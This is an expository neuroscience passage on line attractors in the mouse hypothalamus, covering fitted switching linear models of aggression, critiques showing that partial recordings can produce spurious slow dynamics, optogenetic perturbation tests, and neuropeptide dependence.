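Data-constrained networks are fitted directly to brain recordings, like the models that several groups fitted to the monkey decision data. The position-tracking networks, by contrast, were compared with the brain only after training. In 2023, a model fitted to recordings from a part of the mouse brain that controls fighting had a line attractor. Other researchers then showed that a similar fit can produce a line attractor even when the recorded circuit has none, and the laboratory behind the 2023 result tested it by stimulating neurons in living mice.

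### An aggressive state in the mouse hypothalamus

The hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, helps control innate behaviours such as mating and fighting. Male mice attack when experimenters stimulate a certain group of neurons in its ventromedial part, yet few of these neurons fire specifically during natural attacks. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) looked for a signal in the whole population instead. They re-analysed recordings from six male mice, each of which had spent about five minutes with another male in its home cage. A miniature microscope on each mouse's head had recorded about 130 neurons, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active.

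They fitted each recording with a recurrent switching linear dynamical system:

x(t) = A_z x(t−1) + V_z u(t) + b_z

y(t) = C x(t) + d

Here y is the recorded activity, x is a hidden state with seven or eight variables, and u gives the distance to the other mouse and the angle at which the resident faces it. The label z takes one of three or four values and selects the linear system that applies at each moment. The model can approximate nonlinear dynamics by switching between these systems, and the switching depends on x. For each mouse, Nair and colleagues chose the smallest numbers of variables and labels that captured 90 per cent of the variance.

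Most attacks occurred while one linear system was active. One of its variables decayed with a time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, this variable averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting (a mild form of aggression) and 0.82 during attacks. It stayed high in the pauses between attacks and decayed over tens of seconds after the intruder left. When a second intruder arrived 30 to 60 seconds after the first had left, the state jumped away from the line and then returned to nearly the same point on it.

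The method does not find a line attractor in every recording. In the medial preoptic area, a neighbouring region involved in mating, the fitted models had no slow variable, and activity moved through a repeating sequence as the mouse sniffed, mounted and mated. The ventromedial neurons had a slow variable during encounters with females too, but mostly different cells contributed to it.

Among 14 mice, those that spent more time attacking had longer time constants, and this relationship accounted for 77 per cent of the variance. Nair and colleagues suggest that individual differences in aggressiveness may come from the circuit's dynamics. Longer attacks could also produce the longer time constants, because they give the model a longer stretch of raised activity to fit. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that only perturbing the neurons can settle whether there is a line attractor, and whether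 the region generates the slow activity or receives it from elsewhere.

### The line attractor score

To judge the fitted models by a single number, Nair and colleagues defined a line attractor score:

score = log₂(τ₁/τ₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants of the fitted linear system. In their methods they say that a system with a line attractor scores above 1, which means that its slowest pattern lasts more than twice as long as the next. In their results they treat any score above zero as a sign of a line attractor. That is a very weak test, because τ₁ is the larger of the two by definition and the score can never be negative.

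| Longest time constant | Second longest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 20 s | 2.3 |
| 100 s | 50 s | 1 |
| 100 s | 100 s | 0 |
| 0.8 s | 0.1 s | 3 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the two time constants, so it is informative only alongside their values. For example, the system in the last row has the highest score but loses stored information within a few seconds, while the one in the third row scores zero but could be a good plane attractor.

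The score is also sensitive to small errors in the fit. At 15 frames per second, a time constant of 100 seconds corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.99933, and one of 20 seconds to 0.99667. If the fit underestimated the larger eigenvalue by 0.0005, its time constant would fall to about 57 seconds and the score would fall from 2.3 to 1.5.

### A chain that integrates without an attractor

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, asked whether a fitted model can distinguish two circuits that add up an input by different means. Both circuits are linear networks of the standard form, so the researchers knew the right answer in each case. One is a line attractor network with symmetric weights and a single eigenvalue close to 1. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each stage passes its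 activity to the next and nothing comes back:

τ dz_k/dt = −z_k + z_(k−1)

If a brief pulse sets the first stage to 1, the activity of stage k after a time t is

z_k(t) = (t/τ)^(k−1) e^(−t/τ) / (k−1)!

Each stage is active only briefly, but the summed activity of all N stages stays close to 1 until the signal reaches the end of the chain, after about Nτ. In the version Qian and colleagues used, every stage also connects to the last one, which collects this sum. The table compares the stored total in a chain of 100 stages, each with a 100 ms time constant, with the total in a leaky line attractor with a 10-second time constant.

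| Time after the pulse | Chain | Leaky line attractor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 100% | 82% |
| 5 s | 100% | 61% |
| 8 s | 98% | 45% |
| 10 s | 49% | 37% |
| 12 s | 3% | 30% |

For several seconds the chain is the better memory, although its only fixed point is the state with no activity. All the eigenvalues of its weight matrix are zero, so one would estimate a memory of only 100 ms from a linearization. The chain also tolerates badly tuned weights better than a line attractor does. If every weight is 1 per cent too strong, the total grows by a factor of at most 2.7 before the signal leaves the chain, whereas the activity in a line attractor with 1 per cent too much feedback grows without limit. Each stage can be a pattern spread over many neurons instead of a single neuron, which makes the chain hard to see in a recording.

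Qian and colleagues gave a line attractor network and a chain network a signal to integrate, recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each, and fitted each recording with a linear model of five variables. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. Both also had a line attractor score above 6, which means that their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The line attractor network did work this way, though its model underestimated the time constant. The chain contained no slow pattern, so its model had the wrong mechanism.

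If the activity of each unit in a small model decays over 100 ms, a chain of five units can hold a signal for only about half a second. The model can hold it longer only with an eigenvalue close to 1, so fitting it to longer-lasting activity produces one whether or not the real circuit has one.

### How hidden neurons become self-excitation

To find out which circuits mislead the fit, Qian and colleagues turned to a case that they could solve. Every neuron in the true network receives random noise of the same strength, and the model is a network of the same kind, with one unit for each recorded neuron. With a very long recording and no penalty on large weights, their solution amounts to

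fitted weights = W_rr + W_rh S_hr S_rr⁻¹

Here W_rr contains the true weights among the recorded neurons, and W_rh the weights from the hidden neurons onto the recorded ones. The matrix S_hr S_rr⁻¹, built from covariances, gives the best linear estimate of the hidden activity from the recorded activity. The fit therefore attributes input from hidden neurons to the recorded ones. If there are no hidden neurons, the second term is zero and the fit recovers the true weights.

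Two neurons are enough to show the effect. Suppose neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with weight w, neither neuron has any other connection, and only neuron 1 is recorded. The fitted connection from neuron 1 to itself, calculated from the covariances, is then w²/(2 + w²).

| True weight from neuron 2 to neuron 1 | Fitted self-connection | Fitted time constant | Slowest true time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
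| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 τ | τ |
| 4 | 0.89 | 9 τ | τ |
| 10 | 0.98 | 51 τ | τ |

Neuron 2 makes neuron 1 fluctuate more than neuron 1's own noise could. A model without neuron 2 can produce such large fluctuations from the same noise only if neuron 1's activity decays slowly.

The same thing happens in a long chain when the recording covers only its last 25 stages. The earliest recorded stage gets its input from a hidden stage whose activity is nearly the same as its own, because a signal that has passed through many stages changes slowly. As the chain grows longer, the fit replaces the hidden stage with a self-connection whose weight approaches 1, and the other recorded weights come out correct. Qian and colleagues call this self-connection a spurious autapse (an autapse is a synapse that a neuron makes onto itself).

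The fit does not make this error when the network is symmetric. Symmetric networks are a special case of normal networks, whose activity patterns are perpendicular to one another and evolve independently. Qian and colleagues prove that for any normal network the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues lie between the smallest and largest real parts of the true eigenvalues, so the fit can't overestimate the network's longest time constant. A symmetric line attractor generally still appears as one when few neurons are recorded, but it may look leakier than it is. If the true eigenvalue is 0.999 and 5 per cent of the neurons are recorded, their bound allows an error of the order of 0.02, which could reduce the fitted time constant from 1,000τ to about 50τ.

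In a non-normal network, one pattern can drive another without receiving input from it, as in the chain. Brain circuits are unlikely to be exactly symmetric, and networks that select evidence with a selection vector can't be symmetric. The reassuring result for symmetric networks therefore applies to few of the cases that interest neuroscientists.

### Low-rank and nonlinear networks

Low-rank networks, whose feedback acts along only a few directions, are popular models of the cortex because their activity has few dimensions. Qian and colleagues built some in which the patterns that the feedback responds to are perpendicular to the patterns it produces. All the eigenvalues of such a network are zero, as in the chain. When the weights are strong and the recording is long, a model fitted to a network of rank r has r eigenvalues close to 1. In shorter simulated recordings with weak noise, it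 had r − 1. As a result, when 5 per cent of the neurons were recorded, a rank-two network looked like a line attractor and a rank-three network looked like a plane attractor. The fitted models reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly.

A linear model's activity grows forever if an eigenvalue exceeds 1, which limits the error. In a nonlinear network, firing rates level off, which removes this limit. When Qian and colleagues repeated the low-rank experiment with a tanh response curve, the fitted weights sometimes had eigenvalues above 1, and the models had stable fixed points or limit cycles (closed loops that the state keeps travelling round) that the true network lacked. Four fitting methods produced attractors that did not match the true network's. Adding units to the model to stand in for the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem.

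These results show that either a chain or a line attractor would be expected to produce a close fit and a high score. They do not show that the mouse hypothalamus contains a chain. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of variables that explains enough of the variance, as Nair and colleagues did, which makes the problem worse because a small model favours slow eigenvalues. Qian and colleagues found that this rule would select at most two variables for the two integrator circuits.

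Pushing the recorded neurons would reveal the error in the two-neuron example. With w = 10, a push on neuron 1 actually falls to 37 per cent of its initial size after one time constant τ, while the fitted model predicts that 98 per cent remains. Qian and colleagues therefore recommend perturbing neural activity to test an inferred attractor, and the laboratory that had studied the aggressive mice was already doing so.

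### Stimulating neurons along the line

A test of this kind had succeeded only in the fly's heading circuit, where Kim and colleagues pushed the bump to a new place on the ring. In mice, the microscopes that can stimulate chosen cells require the head to be fixed, which prevents the mouse from fighting. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) instead let head-fixed mice watch a fight, which activates many of the same neurons. In freely moving mice, about 70 per cent of the neurons that contributed to the slow variable did so during both fighting and watching.

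The experiment had four stages:

1. A mouse with its head fixed watched an aggressive male attack another male behind a perforated screen, while a microscope recorded its ventromedial neurons.
2. During the next 15 to 20 minutes, the researchers fitted a switching linear model with two variables, one slow and one fast.
3. They removed the other mice and chose five neurons that contributed strongly to one of the variables and responded to light.
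4. They stimulated all five with focused laser light for 2 seconds at a time, with 20-second gaps, and recorded the rest of the population.

Stimulating neurons of the slow variable in eight mice raised its activity with each pulse. The activity decayed slowly during the gap and did not return to its starting level, so the state moved along the line in steps. Stimulating neurons of the fast variable in seven mice pushed the state off the line during each pulse, and it then returned to near its earlier position. In a further test, the experimenters first moved the state along the line with the slow neurons and then pushed it off with the fast ones. It returned to the new position, as it should if many points on the line attract nearby states. Stimulating neurons that contributed to neither variable did not move the state along either one.

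Vinograd and colleagues excluded the stimulated cells and all neurons within 50 micrometres of them, which stray light might have reached, and the remaining slow neurons still accumulated the pulses. When they stimulated single neurons, about 36 per cent of the pairs of slow neurons showed a stronger influence than any pair of one slow and one fast neuron. In mice whose slow neurons influenced one another more, the slow variable had decayed more slowly while they watched the fight. After the third pulse this relationship accounted for 87 per cent of the variance across eight mice, though a correlation from so few animals is uncertain.

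The results are much stronger evidence for a line attractor than the fit alone, though they leave several questions open. A slowly changing external input could explain a slow variable during a fight, but not why stimulating five cells with light has a lasting effect after the fight is over.

One open question is how long the line holds a value. The effect of the pulses levelled off after the third, which Vinograd and colleagues attribute to the line having an end. A leak could also make the pulses level off. If the stored value decayed with a time constant of 20 seconds, the peaks after four equal pulses would be about 1, 1.37, 1.50 and 1.55. With a time constant of 100 seconds, which is within their range of 50 to 200 seconds, the peaks would be 1, 1.82, 2.49 and 3.04 and would still be rising. Longer gaps after a single pulse would help show whether the line has an end or leaks.

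Another question is whether the resting states form a continuum. A few pulses bring the state to a few positions, which could be points on a line or separate resting states. A chain also remains possible in principle, because the effect of a push on its early stages would last until the signal reached the end. But a chain of brief stages would pass the activity from one group of neurons to another, whereas individual slow neurons in these recordings stayed active for a long time. Qian and colleagues, writing after the first results of these experiments, leave open how precisely an experimenter must aim the stimulation to tell the two circuits apart.

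The neurons may also influence each other indirectly, through other brain regions. The stimulation did not visibly change the behaviour of the mice, so the experiment shows that the neurons can store a value but not that the stored value makes a mouse more aggressive.

### Slow chemical signals

A time constant of 100 seconds makes the known problem of tuning the weights precisely much worse. Vinograd and colleagues calculate the network's time constant with the usual formula, τ/(1 − λ), but take τ to be the time constant of the synapses. With ordinary fast synapses (τ = 0.1 s), λ must be 0.999, and a 1 per cent decrease in the weights would cut the network's time constant to about 9 seconds. With synapses that act over 20 seconds, λ = 0.8 is enough, and a 1 per cent change in the weights in either direction would keep the time constant between 96 and 104 seconds.

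Vinograd and colleagues simulated 1,000 spiking neurons, 200 of which formed a more densely connected group. Networks with fast synapses did not reach the observed time constants at any connection density they tried. Networks with synapses that act over about 20 seconds did, and strong inhibition let them do so at the measured density of 36 per cent. The researchers suggest that the circuit uses slow signalling molecules such as neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release and that act on other neurons for seconds or longer.

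In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling* (2024), Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing to disrupt the receptors for the neuropeptides oxytocin and vasopressin in the ventromedial neurons of adult mice. The mice attacked less, persistent activity decreased, and the line attractor disappeared from the neural dynamics. Overall activity fell only slightly, and the neurons still distinguished between males and females and between behaviours. The persistence therefore depends on these signals, not just on the neurons being active.

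The experiment does not establish the geometry, since a chain whose stages relied on the same receptors would also lose its memory. It does change what "line attractor" means here. In the classical account, each neuron's activity decays quickly and precise feedback supplies the whole memory, whereas here slow signals would supply much of it and feedback would make it last about five times as long. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, reports a line attractor in the ventromedial hypothalamus of female mice during mating. A later review of this work, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), describes the line attractors as approximate and treats how cells and circuits implement them as an open question.

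### Good fits and true mechanisms

A model can fit well and have the wrong mechanism even if the recording includes every neuron. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) showed this in a simulated zebrafish larva that turns and swims in response to moving stripes. They knew the wiring of its visual circuit and recorded all 36 units in the part they modelled. To find the best predictor of the activity, they used an automated search in which a language model wrote and revised the code of candidate models. They trained the candidates on three patterns of motion and kept a fourth for testing.

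The best candidate predicted the three familiar patterns with almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but its predictions were much worse on the fourth. It had strong connections among the units of one visual area, the late pretectum, which are not connected to one another in the simulated fish. The candidate was therefore using memory where the simulated fish's circuit uses visual input. This resembles the self-connection that Qian and colleagues found, but here there were no hidden neurons to cause it.

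Lueckmann and colleagues then constrained the search with a diagram of which connections exist, without their strengths or signs. The best model now predicted the fourth pattern well, and the error in its effective connections fell more than thirtyfold. It had no false connections because the diagram ruled them out, but it recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition without being given it. Such a diagram exists for the fly's heading circuit, but Nair and colleagues list mapping the connections in the mouse hypothalamus as future work.

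When they removed the visual input from the true circuit in their simulation, the circuit predicted the fish's activity less accurately than a simple average of past activity did. The circuit's activity decayed to rest, while the moving stripes kept driving the fish's activity. A fit that ignores a steady input will therefore favour models that sustain activity on their own. Nair and colleagues found similar time constants with and without their measurements of the other mouse's position, but those measurements may not capture every input to the neurons, such as smell.

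A model's dynamics can also be wrong even when its internal state accurately encodes the hidden state of the system. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) simulated the classic equations for a nerve cell, in which three hidden quantities called gates control the currents through the membrane. They trained a model on current and voltage alone, then tried to decode the gates from its internal state. In experiments where the voltage was fixed in advance, a simple decoder recovered the fastest gate almost perfectly (R² above 0.99, compared with 0.976 from the voltage alone). But when they converted changes in the model's state into changes in the gates, the results disagreed with the true equations.

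The true gates relax as dx/dt = (x_∞ − x)/τ, so an error e in a gate's value contributes an error of e/τ to its speed. An error of 0.01 produces a speed error of 0.002 per millisecond if τ is 5 ms, but 0.1 per millisecond if τ is 0.1 ms. An error in the model's equation of motion can add to this one or cancel it. Similarly, accurately decoding an animal's aggressiveness from a fitted state does not establish that the model's drift along a line attractor is correct.

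Interventions can supply what passive recordings lack. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, fit models of the form

x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise

where g gives the hidden dynamics, u is the stimulation and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The mask m is 0 for any hidden variable under stimulation and 1 for the others, so stimulation replaces a variable's usual dynamics for that step. Without stimulation, one could rotate or stretch the hidden state, adjust g to match, and obtain a different model that predicts exactly the same recordings. Stimulating one variable at a time rules out such mixtures. Tolle and colleagues prove that the dynamics are then unique, apart from the order, scale and zero point of the variables, if for every pair of variables some stimulation reaches one and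 not the other, and if certain other conditions hold.

In simulations, three mechanisms of decision-making can produce indistinguishable recordings: decay to a single resting state, integration along a line attractor, and a system with two stable states. When trained with stimulation, a nonlinear model recovered the flow of all three. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the third's two stable states into one. Distinguishing the mechanisms therefore requires both stimulation and a model flexible enough to represent them all.

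The proof also assumes that the noise-free activity of the recorded neurons determines the whole hidden state. Tolle and colleagues could guarantee this in the simulation, where ten recorded signals reflected two hidden variables. The assumption fails for the chain that Qian and colleagues recorded at 5 per cent, because many of the hidden stages have no distinct effect on the recorded neurons at a given moment. The mouse experiments also used a different kind of stimulation from the kind in the proof, since light adds to a neuron's activity without cutting off its other inputs. The proof therefore doesn't yet apply to the hypothalamus.
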